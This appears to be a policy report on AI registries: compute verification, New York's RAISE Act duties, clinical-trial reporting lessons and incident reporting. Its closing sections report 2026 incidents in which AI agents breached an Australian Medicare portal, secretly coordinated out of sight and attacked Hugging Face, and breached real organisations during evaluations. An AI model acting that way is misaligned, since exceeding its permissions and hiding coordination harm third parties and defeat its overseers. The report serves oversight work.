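Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested such checks on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and on three models from the Pythia series with between 70 million and a billion parameters. They also found a test that uses less compute. A model briefly does better on data it has just processed than on similar unseen data, so an inspector can check whether each checkpoint does better on the data that supposedly came just before it. Testing 1 percent of the data this way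 and checking the declared data order uses about 1.3 percent of the original training compute, excluding the compute needed to repeat any segments.

The memory test exposed fake checkpoints that the researchers had made by averaging others, and a transcript that joined two different runs. It didn't detect extra training data, because an inspector cannot test for data that nobody declared. This gap matters most for a compute entry, because a developer that understates its compute has to hide training. But when Choi and colleagues secretly added 5 percent computer code to one segment's training data, the weights moved suspiciously far, and repeating the segment confirmed the discrepancy.

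How many segments an inspector must repeat depends on how widely the developer spread the undeclared training. If a run has 1,000 segments and 50 contain undeclared training, repeating 57 at random gives a 95 percent chance of hitting at least one. If only one segment contains it, the inspector would have to repeat 950 for the same chance. To understate its compute by a tenth, a developer would have to hide a tenth of the run, not just a few extra documents. Hiding that much should either affect many segments or make a few of them look very odd.

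A developer could also divide a long run into several short ones and claim that each began from scratch. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that officials can recreate from a published formula and a short number. Reinforcement learning remains a gap because Choi and colleagues' method relies on fixing the data order in advance, and in reinforcement learning the model generates its data as it trains. This stage accounted for 29 percent of the example model's compute.

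### What researchers have built since 2023

Newer designs make it harder to fake a transcript after the inspector has chosen what to check. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer files a hash covering a whole batch of checkpoints before a random draw selects the segments to check. The developer keeps those segments and deletes the rest, which saves a lot of storage. The draw follows each full pass through the data. Training a large language model may take only about one pass, so a registry would need more frequent draws. *OVIG* (2026) also repeats the training between committed checkpoints, and each checkpoint includes the running values that the training software needs to resume.

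Other work tries to remove the rounding differences. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) exactly reproduced matrix multiplications from three Nvidia chip designs on an ordinary processor. The method doesn't require the developer to slow down training. Matrix multiplication is most of the work in training, but an exact replay also has to match the order in which thousands of chips combine their results.

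In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn also controlled that order. They trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 Nvidia H100 chips for about a month. Anyone can repeat any training step on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same result. By the usual formula, the run took about 4 × 10^21 operations, or one 25,000th of New York's threshold. They reported that their system took about five times as long as standard training, but this left out the time spent computing a hash after every step. With the hash included, it took nearly seven times as long.

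Exact replay is very useful for finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a developer can plant with a few pieces of data, but it seems excessive for checking a compute figure. At five times the cost, the example model would need $700 million of chip time instead of $140 million, whereas approximate replay of 57 of 1,000 segments would add about $8 million. Open-1B also avoided the confidentiality problem because Gensyn published all the data.

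For developers that keep their data secret, Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips with no outside connection that both sides have approved. The developer first gives officials only hashes of its files, and later loads the files themselves onto the cluster. The cluster checks that they match the hashes, repeats the chosen segments and reports whether they passed, so officials never see the files.

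### Showing that no undeclared run took place

A complete registry also depends on the claim that a developer trained no undeclared model above the threshold. Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre could support this claim by elimination. It records what its chips did, inspectors verify those records, and the operator shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

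For the developer with 100,000 chips, a run of 10^26 operations would take 8 percent of the year's chip-hours at 40 percent utilisation, but only about 3 percent at full speed. A cautious inspector would allow for the more efficient run, so the developer would have to account for nearly 97 percent of its chip-hours. Software that misclassifies 5 percent of workloads can't meet that standard by itself. Receipts would help a good deal, since an idle chip would produce a receipt for zero operations and its hours would need no further explanation.

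Inspectors can also look for the run directly by checking the hashes stored on the chips. Under Shavit's formula, they would have to inspect about 150 of the 100,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 10^26 operations within a month of its end. This assumes that each chip saves a hash about every ten days. With a million chips, they would need about 1,500 inspections a year, still only 0.15 percent of the total. The method therefore works much better for large developers than a compute balance does.

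These checks cover only the chips that officials know about, so Petrie and colleagues limit their version of the negative claim to a specified set of devices. If the developer trained its hidden model on 8,000 unregistered chips, the other 92,000 would still produce genuine receipts with valid signatures, and inspectors would find nothing wrong. Officials can notice that a chip's receipts are missing only if its serial number is on a list.

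Chips that were never smuggled can also go untracked. Shavit pointed out in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to locate some of them. He would also exempt some chips used for climate modelling, education and small-scale research. Several owners could pool their untracked chips, so officials can rule out only runs too large for all the untracked and exempt chips that a developer could obtain. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest looking for hidden data centres by other means, such as whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work.

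### How ready the technology is

Ansari's April 2026 review rated these mechanisms by how much development they still needed.

| Mechanism | What exists | What is missing | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metering on the chip | H100 counters for operations, data traffic and power | Protection from an owner who alters the counts | Needs research and development |
| Workload classification | Software that works with cooperative customers | Tests against disguised workloads | Usable now with cooperative customers |
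| Attestation of a whole run | Signed reports from single chips | Secure reports covering thousands of chips | Needs research and development |
| Repeating part of a run | Experiments on small models | Proven resistance to forged transcripts | Needs research and development |

The H100 has a key fused into it at the factory and can sign reports about its own state. But Nvidia designed its activity counters for finding faults, and anyone with access to the chip's built-in software can tamper with them. Ansari recommends the counters for domestic regulation where companies cooperate. They seem the best option for now for a register like New York's. Many wrong entries will probably come from bad assumptions about utilisation, and a counter would correct those even if it couldn't stop a determined cheat.

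Petrie and colleagues reported in April 2025 that the protected mode on AI chips did not yet work across several chips, and that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would support this. Ansari repeated the claim about this limitation a year later based on the same report, so the claim may be out of date.

A tamper-resistant meter needs new hardware. One design that Ansari describes spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, using less than 1 percent of an H100's transistors. Petrie and colleagues would put a separate "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world, inside an enclosure that erases the signing key if anyone opens it. Nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version could be ready in less than two years and fitted to existing chips. For mechanisms built into chips, Ansari cites a longer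 estimate of 18 months to four years of development and another four years before enough were in use. If work began in early 2027, enough would be in use by mid-2032 at the earliest and possibly not until early 2035.

Security is the main reason for the delay. Anyone who extracts a chip's private key can sign false receipts, and the owner has unlimited time alone with the chip. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas on ordinary processors, sometimes by measuring power use or timing. Shavit expects most physical attacks to leave damage that an inspector could see, so signed receipts would still require some site visits. Baker and colleagues think determined states could probably get around the technical methods until much more research is done.

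### Surveillance, cost and the chipmaker

O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that governments could use such hardware to expand surveillance. They would restrict it to the chips used for frontier AI, since high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023. A count of operations also does not show what users typed. The more serious worry is that the same hardware could control the chip as well as measure it, for example by blocking it from running without a government licence. A registry needs only the measurements, so lawmakers could forbid the control functions. But Petrie and colleagues want their processor to accept new rules through software updates, which a later government could use to add those functions. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

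Saving a snapshot on one chip can hold up every other chip in the run, and a single checkpoint may take up terabytes. Shavit argues that developers would accept an overhead of 1 percent far more readily than 20 percent. For the example model, the memory tests would cost about $1.8 million and the 57 repeated segments another $8 million, together 7 percent of the run's cost. Officials could reduce this by repeating only the segments that looked suspicious and a few chosen at random.

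Receipts also require trust in the chipmaker, which could work with a developer to disable the logging. Google designs its own AI chips, so it could be certifying the same measurements it reports to a registry. Shavit proposes using open-source security components, whose designs outsiders can examine for backdoors. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed by 2023 to adopt one called Caliptra. However, publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, and Baker and colleagues list checking a finished chip against its design as an unsolved problem. They suggest measuring from outside the chip instead, with power sensors or devices that intercept the data passing between chips. Officials could have someone other than the chipmaker build these and fit them to existing machines, but nobody yet has a reliable way to tell from the intercepted data whether a cluster ran only the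 work its owner declared.

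## Recording safety obligations and whether they were met

No instrument can record whether a company tested a model properly before releasing it, although a chip can sign a count of its operations. To check a safety obligation, officials need an entry that lists who owes the duty, its source (such as a statute, official guidance or the developer's own promise), the required act, the deadline, the evidence that would prove the act took place, and who checks that evidence. The entry also needs a status and a version history, because duties change and officials correct their findings.

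The status field should distinguish three claims. "Filed" means a document arrived. "Reviewed" means a named official read it on a recorded date and compared it with written criteria. "Met" means the official found evidence that the developer did what the duty requires.

Suppose a developer must test a model by 1 June and report the results by 1 July. It tests the model in May but reports in August. The register needs separate entries for testing and reporting, because the developer met the first duty and was late with the second. A register that recorded only whether the report was filed on time would rate this developer below one that reported on time about tests it never ran.

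A register also needs separate labels for duties that are not yet due, that the developer failed to meet, that have been withdrawn, or that officials can't assess from the available evidence. Otherwise an empty box could mean any of these.

### New York's quarterly risk summary

New York State Senate bill S. 8828 requires large frontier developers to send DIGIT, every three months, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from their internal use of frontier models, such as letting a model write the company's own code or run its experiments. A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model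 that evades control.

The statute doesn't fix a calendar date. According to the National Law Review, current guidance from the Department of Financial Services sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of the calendar quarter. An entry for an imaginary developer's first summary might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who owes it | Example AI, Inc., a large frontier developer |
| Source | General Business Law, section 1422(2); department guidance for the deadline |
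| Act required | Send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, January to March 2027 |
| Deadline | 30 April 2027, unless DIGIT has agreed to another schedule in writing |
| Evidence | Dated receipt from the portal; the summary; a list of the assessments behind it |
| Who verifies | DIGIT confirms receipt; the statute assigns nobody to check the content |
| Status | Filed 28 April 2027; not reviewed; not yet known whether met |
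| Version history | 28 April: original. 12 May: correction adding an assessment the company had left out |

The next two deadlines would be 30 July and 30 October 2027, and the second is a Saturday. New York law normally moves a deadline that falls on a weekend to the next business day, so the register should calculate the date instead of leaving each company to work it out.

The word "any" makes it hard to tell whether a developer has met the duty. On a narrow reading, a developer has to summarise only the assessments it made, so one that made none has nothing to file. On a broader reading, it must make at least one every quarter. In September 2026, the local radio station WRFA listed "quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks" among the things that developers must file. The statute's wording fits the narrow reading better. However, a developer must also follow its own safety framework,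 which has to explain how it assesses risks from internal use. If the framework commits the developer to monthly assessments, a quarter without any would breach that commitment even if no summary was due.

DIGIT could deal with much of this by requiring a nil return, a signed statement that the developer made no assessment during the quarter. Officials could then distinguish a company that had nothing to summarise from one that forgot to file. A nil return would also be informative by itself, since officials should probably contact a company that uses its most powerful models every day but never assesses the risk.

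Deadlines may also differ between companies, because a developer can propose another reasonable schedule. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to consider negotiating for less frequent summaries. If DIGIT agreed to half-yearly filing, a developer with nothing on file in May would be compliant. The register therefore has to record the agreed schedule and the date of the agreement, so that officials don't accuse compliant companies of missing a deadline.

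### What a review of the summary could involve

The statute requires DIGIT to review critical safety incident reports from developers, but not quarterly summaries. It also doesn't specify what a good summary contains.

The department has already had to judge risk assessments in cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity rules require the companies it regulates to assess their risks, but don't describe an adequate assessment. In September 2026 it sent those companies a letter listing common failings. Mondaq's *NYDFS Sets Important Expectations For Part 500 Risk Assessments* summarises the letter. Some assessments left out part of the company's equipment, used weak or inconsistent methods, or had little effect on the security programme they were supposed to guide. The department expects companies to document which control addresses each risk and why they accepted any risk that remained. It also wants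 them to use the same criteria for likelihood and impact each time, so that results can be compared.

The letter doesn't apply to the RAISE Act, but DIGIT could easily adapt it. A reviewer could check whether a summary covers every frontier model the company uses internally, whether the method has changed since the last quarter, and what the company did about each risk it found. If a developer rated the risk of a model evading its controls as "moderate" in March and "low" in June, the reviewer would want to know whether the company had added a safeguard or only changed the rating scale.

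The department learned about the failings in cybersecurity assessments by examining companies and interviewing their staff. The RAISE Act doesn't expressly give DIGIT a right to see the assessments behind a summary, but the office can make rules and consider further reporting requirements. A reviewer who has only the summary can notice that important matters are missing but will struggle to show that a confidently worded paragraph is false. The Act penalizes failure to send a "compliant document" but doesn't define the term.

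The register should also record who found that a developer failed to meet the duty. DIGIT may believe that a summary is inadequate, but the attorney general has to bring a civil action to recover the main penalties. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) explains that the unit, part of her Economic Justice Division, will lead her enforcement of the Act. DIGIT may send summaries to other authorities, and must consider sending them to the attorney general where appropriate. The register should therefore distinguish an official's opinion, a lawsuit and a court's decision, and give the date of each.

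The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. Publishing only the developer's name, the quarter and the filing date would show outsiders who files late but reveal very little about the developer's models. The Act doesn't require DIGIT to publish even this, though DIGIT's rulemaking power covers publication requirements.

### A duty to follow one's own framework

Large developers must also write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they manage catastrophic risk. It must cover ten subjects, including testing thresholds, mitigations, outside evaluators and the security of model weights.

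An official can easily check some parts of this duty, such as whether the framework is on the company's website and covers the ten subjects. The yearly review is harder to check, because a developer has to update the document only "as appropriate". An unchanged framework may have been reviewed carefully or not at all. To tell which, the official would need a dated record of who reviewed it and what they considered.

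If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. An official who saves a copy every week will spot the change, but the 30 days run from the modification, and the company may be the only one that knows when it changed its internal rules. A register could include both the modification and publication dates, but the modification date would rest on the company's word unless somebody checked it against the company's records.

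Compliance is much harder to record because a framework may contain dozens of promises. Officials would have to give each one its own entry. The following examples are invented:

| Promise | Evidence | What an official could mark |
|---|---|---|
| Finish biological-weapons tests before releasing a model | Dated test report and release date | Met or unmet |
| Hire an outside evaluator for models above a stated capability score | Score, contract and evaluator's report | Met or unmet, if the score is reliable |
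| Apply mitigations appropriate to the risk | Options considered and reasons for the choice | Reviewed; unmet only in an extreme case |
| Keep catastrophic risk acceptably low | No agreed measure | Cannot be judged |

Even the first promise is only partly checkable. An official can confirm that the tests came before the release, but would need an expert to judge whether the tests were any good.

Suppose a framework contains 40 promises, and officials find that the developer kept 30 and broke one, but nobody can tell whether it kept the other nine. The broken promise is enough to mark the overall duty as unmet, since the Act penalises a developer that fails to comply with its framework. Even if the developer had kept that promise, officials couldn't honestly mark the duty as met, because they would need evidence that it had kept all 40.

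This gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because a promise of "appropriate" testing is harder to break than a promise to test every model for 200 hours. The Act discourages vagueness by requiring the framework to describe the company's approach "in detail", but people can reasonably disagree about how much detail that means. The Binghamton research centre that will help DIGIT review frameworks could be very useful if it objected to promises that nobody could check. However, reading a framework wouldn't show whether the company followed it.

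Officials can compare the framework with the transparency report for each new frontier model. In that report, a large developer must summarise its risk assessments and their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. If the developer promised an outside evaluation in its framework but mentions none in the report, officials can ask why. A materially false statement about compliance is itself a violation, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

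The best evidence of whether a developer met its obligations will probably remain inside the company. The National Law Review advises developers to assign an owner to each commitment and preserve evidence of how assessments influenced decisions. A company that follows this advice will have most of an obligation register, which an auditor could use as a starting point.

### Promises that no law enforces

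Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied stronger safeguards to more capable models and included a pledge to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

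In a ledger, the old pledge would stay visible with its original date and the words "withdrawn, 24 February 2026". The new commitments would appear beneath it with their own deadlines. It would be unfair to mark the pledge as unmet without evidence that the conditions for a pause arose while it was in force, and equally wrong to mark it as met if they never arose, because the pledge would not have been tested. An official would have to establish what Anthropic knew about its models and safeguards at the time, which would take evidence beyond the text of the policy.

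Anthropic has published earlier versions of the policy, so a determined reader can already compare them. An official ledger wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from changing the policy, but it would add a copy that the company couldn't remove and would describe changes by different companies in the same terms.

New York's law wouldn't necessarily have stopped it either. A developer may weaken the framework the law requires if it publishes the new text with a justification and still covers the ten subjects. Officials then need the version history to know which promise applied. If a developer releases a model on 1 March under a framework that promises outside testing, and drops that promise on 10 March, officials should judge the release by the earlier text. Without dated copies, the developer could point to the current version and appear to have complied.

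President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

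A public record could give each company one line for each of those three commitments, or 18 lines in total. The board committee is the easiest to check, since a company can publish the committee's members and the date of its first meeting. The entry for the auditor should name the firm, describe what it may examine and state whether its findings will be public. The "internal controls" commitment would need a list of specific controls before anyone could assess it. If a commitment has no deadline, a company that has done nothing cannot be recorded as late, so an official can record only how long the commitment has been open.

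A company can create some legal risk by claiming to have kept a promise, even an unenforceable one. Crowell & Moring note that New York's attorney general has broad powers over deceptive business practices, and advise companies to compare their public claims about AI safety with what they actually do. A company that quietly ignored the accord would probably face no penalty under it, but if it told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when no auditor existed, the attorney general could investigate. A dated public record would help her prove what the company had said.

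### How outsiders track the promises

Researchers and campaigners already keep partial records of this kind. The most systematic is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), in which Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises the companies had made to the Biden administration. They divided each promise into indicators and looked for public evidence that the company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On the promise to protect model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

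A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence, which isn't the same as finding poor security. A company may protect its weights well but say nothing, partly because a detailed description could help a thief. Outside researchers then have to either accept the company's word or give it no credit. An official register could instead let an inspector see the evidence in private and publish only the finding.

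Counting published safety documents is easier than checking whether companies follow them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe AI risks before the next summit, in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed. In March 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 with published frameworks, or 60 percent. METR was comparing the contents of the documents and didn't audit whether companies followed them, so its count gives no figure for compliance.

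The Midas Project, a watchdog group, also monitors companies' policy pages for changes, including unannounced ones. Its method resembles a ledger because it saves the old text before the company replaces it. But it can record only changes to public documents, so it would not detect a company that stopped following its policy without changing the text.

Outsiders have been able to check some promises only because insiders talked. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would spend four years devoting 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the research team never received close to that amount. A good obligation entry would have recorded the total at the start, because 20 percent of an undisclosed amount is impossible to check. The compute ledger could then have supplied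 the evidence, if it recorded which team used the chips.

### The test case from medicine

Clinical trials show what happens when a law combines a public register, a clear duty and a deadline that anyone can calculate. Since 2007, US law has required the organisations responsible for many trials of drugs and medical devices to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the National Library of Medicine's public website. The law is meant to stop companies and universities from hiding disappointing results. A rule that took effect in January 2017 clarified which trials the law covered.

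Results are normally due one year after the "primary completion date", when researchers collect the last measurement for the trial's main outcome. If the main outcome is blood pressure and the last patient has that reading on 15 March 2027, the results are due by 15 March 2028, even if researchers follow the patients for another two years to look for side effects. A sponsor seeking approval for a new product or a new use can file a certificate that moves the deadline to as late as two years after the certificate's date, though an approval can end the delay sooner. Sponsors can also ask for an extension for good cause.

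The public entry contains the fields needed for this calculation, so a computer can identify overdue trials. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre did this in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020). They downloaded the register each month from March 2018 to September 2019, identified the trials that the law covered, and excluded those that were not yet due or had a certificate. They counted a trial as reported once the sponsor had submitted results, even if the library was still checking them.

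Of 4,209 trials due to report results, 1,722 (41 percent) had done so within the one-year limit. Another 964 had reported late, bringing the total to 64 percent, and the remaining 1,523 had not reported any. The median time to submission was 424 days, about two months over the limit, and on-time reporting had not improved since July 2018.

These figures are poor for a legal duty, but those in an earlier study, *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson and colleagues, 2015), were worse. Only 13 percent of trials from 2008 to 2012 had posted results within a year, and 38 percent had posted them at any time. The comparison is imperfect because the older entries lacked some of the fields needed to tell which trials the law covered, so Anderson and colleagues had to estimate. New York's register has a similar gap because it need not record compute.

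Companies reported on time more often than universities and hospitals, and the odds of reporting on time were almost 12 times as high for sponsors with many trials as for those with few. Large organisations can employ people to file these reports. That is encouraging for New York, where the quarterly summaries will come from a small number of rich companies with compliance staff. The quarterly deadline is also harder to manipulate than a trial's, which depends on a primary completion date that the sponsor enters. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps earlier versions of each entry, so readers can see when a sponsor moved the date.

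Posted results may also be wrong, because library staff do not check them against patients' records. The staff do look for obvious mistakes and inconsistencies, such as an outcome table with more patients than the trial enrolled, and the sponsor normally has 25 days to respond to their comments.

Later figures from the 2020 study's team are somewhat better, with its tracker showing results for roughly three quarters of due trials. Part of that rise may come from old trials having had more time to report, so it doesn't show how many now meet the deadline. In a 2022 report, the health department's inspector general examined 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health whose results were due in 2019 and 2020. Only about half had reported on time, and about a third had not reported at all. These weak results are harder to excuse because the funder could have withheld further grants from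 the organisations responsible.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the duty, can fine a sponsor up to $10,000, and then up to $10,000 a day if the violation continues for more than 30 days after a formal notice. Inflation adjustments have since raised these amounts. The agency sent its first formal notice in April 2021, almost 14 years after Congress passed the law, to Acceleron Pharma over a kidney cancer trial. By 2024 it had issued a handful of notices and announced no fines. It is unclear whether it has fined anyone since.

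Less formal warnings seem to have worked much better than this record suggests. Before a formal notice, the FDA sends a preliminary letter that gives the sponsor 30 days to correct the problem. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross found in *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (2021) that the agency had sent fewer than 60 of these letters since 2013, and that most recipients then supplied the missing information. The 2020 study used software to identify more than 1,500 trials that were missing results on a single day, and the FDA could have used the same software to list the sponsors to write to.

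## Recording incidents and estimating the missing ones

Software can list overdue trial results because each trial is registered before its results are due. Incidents have no such earlier entry, so if a developer doesn't report one, the register doesn't show that anything is missing. Officials therefore need a definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting it, and a way to estimate how many go unreported.

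### What counts as an incident

New York and California use essentially the same definition. In bill S. 8828 from the New York State Senate, any of these is a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
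- A frontier model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The injury requirement excludes many incidents. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first item until somebody was hurt.

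The EU's definition is broader. Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of weights, whether or not anyone is injured. The Code is voluntary, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission accepts it as adequate for showing compliance. A developer that hasn't signed it could argue that a breach with no other serious harm falls outside Article 3(49).

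### What starts each clock

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Frontier developers, to DIGIT | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours |
| California | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Discovering the incident | 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models, to the Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

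In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Infobae notes that in New York this warning does not replace the 72-hour report. New York's statute applies the reporting duty to all frontier developers, although the law firm Davis Polk describes it as a duty for large developers. Only large developers face the Act's penalty for failing to report.

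What starts the reporting clock matters as much as the deadline. Under California's statute, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, the clock runs from "discovering the critical safety incident". A developer that learned of an event on 1 March but took a month to decide whether the event met the definition could argue that it discovered the incident on 1 April. New York's wording makes that argument harder, because the clock can start before the developer reaches a conclusion. The National Law Review therefore advises companies to assess the trigger while they investigate, and to record when they learned the relevant facts and who assessed them.

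Neither state counts its reporting deadline from when evidence of an incident first appears in a developer's logs. A company that rarely reviews its logs can therefore meet both deadlines and still report an incident months after it happened.

The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days, so the deadlines in the table come from the Code. Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, have a separate duty under Article 73, which the European Commission (2025) covers in draft guidance. They will probably file few reports under Article 73 until the postponed high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

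### Three disclosures from 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the government agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then hacked the Medicare website and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records.

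During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data sets. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. According to Anadolu Agency, one model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others learned of it |
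|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | Services Australia: email of 10 September, read on 11 September. Public: by 24 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Public: 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unclear | Public: 30 July |

A register should record times with their time zones, as the Medicare incident shows. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI took 84 days to notify the government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That count runs from 18 June, the US date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. Measured in one time zone, the gap was about 83 days. A difference of one day matters little here, but it is a third of New York's deadline.

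About 54 of those days passed before OpenAI noticed the breach, which it found after the Hugging Face attack while reviewing what the documents call "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The other 29 passed between its internal record and its email. If the breach had been reportable under all three rules, OpenAI's reports would have been due by 15 August in New York, 17 August under the EU Code and 27 August in California.

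What Tom's Hardware calls the first known breach of a government system by rogue AI agents probably wasn't reportable in New York or California. The two states share a definition of a reportable incident, and the breach may fall outside it. Nobody was hurt, nobody stole any weights, and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic. The definition also covers deception, but it requires the agent to have deceived OpenAI, and this agent got around blocks on an Australian website. It is unclear whether it deceived OpenAI, or whether the episode showed materially greater catastrophic risk. New York's law was not yet in force either.

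The Hugging Face attack fits the definition better. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Agents that secretly coordinate could well be deceiving their developer to get around its controls. But METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and a lawyer could argue that this did not demonstrate greater catastrophic risk. It is also unclear whether the exemption for tests applies, because a cybersecurity evaluation is not necessarily designed to provoke deception.

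If the attack did qualify, California's deadline was 4 August and the EU Code's would have been 25 July. OpenAI could have read about the attack from 16 July, but the Code's five days start only when a company knows its own model was involved, which OpenAI learned on 20 July.

Anthropic's disclosure is hardest to judge because it is unclear when the company learned of each breach. The breaches do not seem to have caused the injury that most of the definition requires, and a misconfigured evaluation does not by itself involve a model deceiving its developer. The EU Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits all three cases better, but it is unclear whether the Code covered every model involved, some of which were internal.

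Australia's experience also shows that a notice can sit unread after the developer sends it. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff checked it once a day and read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, says the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity authority, on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. A portal that issued receipts and had an official on duty would have avoided much of this delay.

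According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI had planned to finish investigating before it gave the Australian agencies a full report, and later conceded that it should have told them sooner what it knew. Under the EU Code, signatories must file a preliminary report, update it at least every four weeks while the case is unresolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. New York and California allow developers to amend their first report but don't require them to, so a vague early account may never be updated.

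### New York's four fields

New York's form must record the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. California requires the same four fields, which are enough to alert an official but too few to build a history of incidents.

The most awkward omission is the date the developer learned of the incident, because without it an official can't tell whether the report met the 72-hour deadline. The EU Code's list of nine items also omits this date, though it includes the start and end of the incident, the model involved, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the root cause and the company's response.

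New York's incident report form has no field for a model identifier, so two reports about the same model may look unrelated unless the developer names it. The form doesn't require a severity rating, so a yearly count would give an attempted deception the same weight as a disaster. It also has no place to link an incident to an earlier one, though an analyst would want to know, for example, that the Medicare breach and the Hugging Face attack both involved OpenAI's agents, and that the attack led to the discovery of the breach.

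The fourth field is useful but crude. All three 2026 disclosures concerned models that the developers were running themselves, so a yes-or-no answer about internal use might be the same for each.

DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to ask for more. Five additions would make the Medicare case much easier to follow:

| Added field | Entry for the Medicare breach |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Internal OpenAI model; exact version needed |
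| Developer first knew | By 12 August 2026, through a review of old runs |
| Severity | Unauthorised access to a government server; no known injury or access to patient records |
| Related incidents | Found during the review after the Hugging Face attack |
| Status | Open until the Australian investigations finish |

A short severity scale would be enough if it rated actual and potential harm separately. For example, an agent that enters a hospital's control system and leaves without changing anything has caused little harm, but it could easily have caused a lot. Under the EU Code, developers should report patterns in such "near misses" when these seem connected to a serious incident, but they aren't asked to report every near miss.

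### What the states will publish

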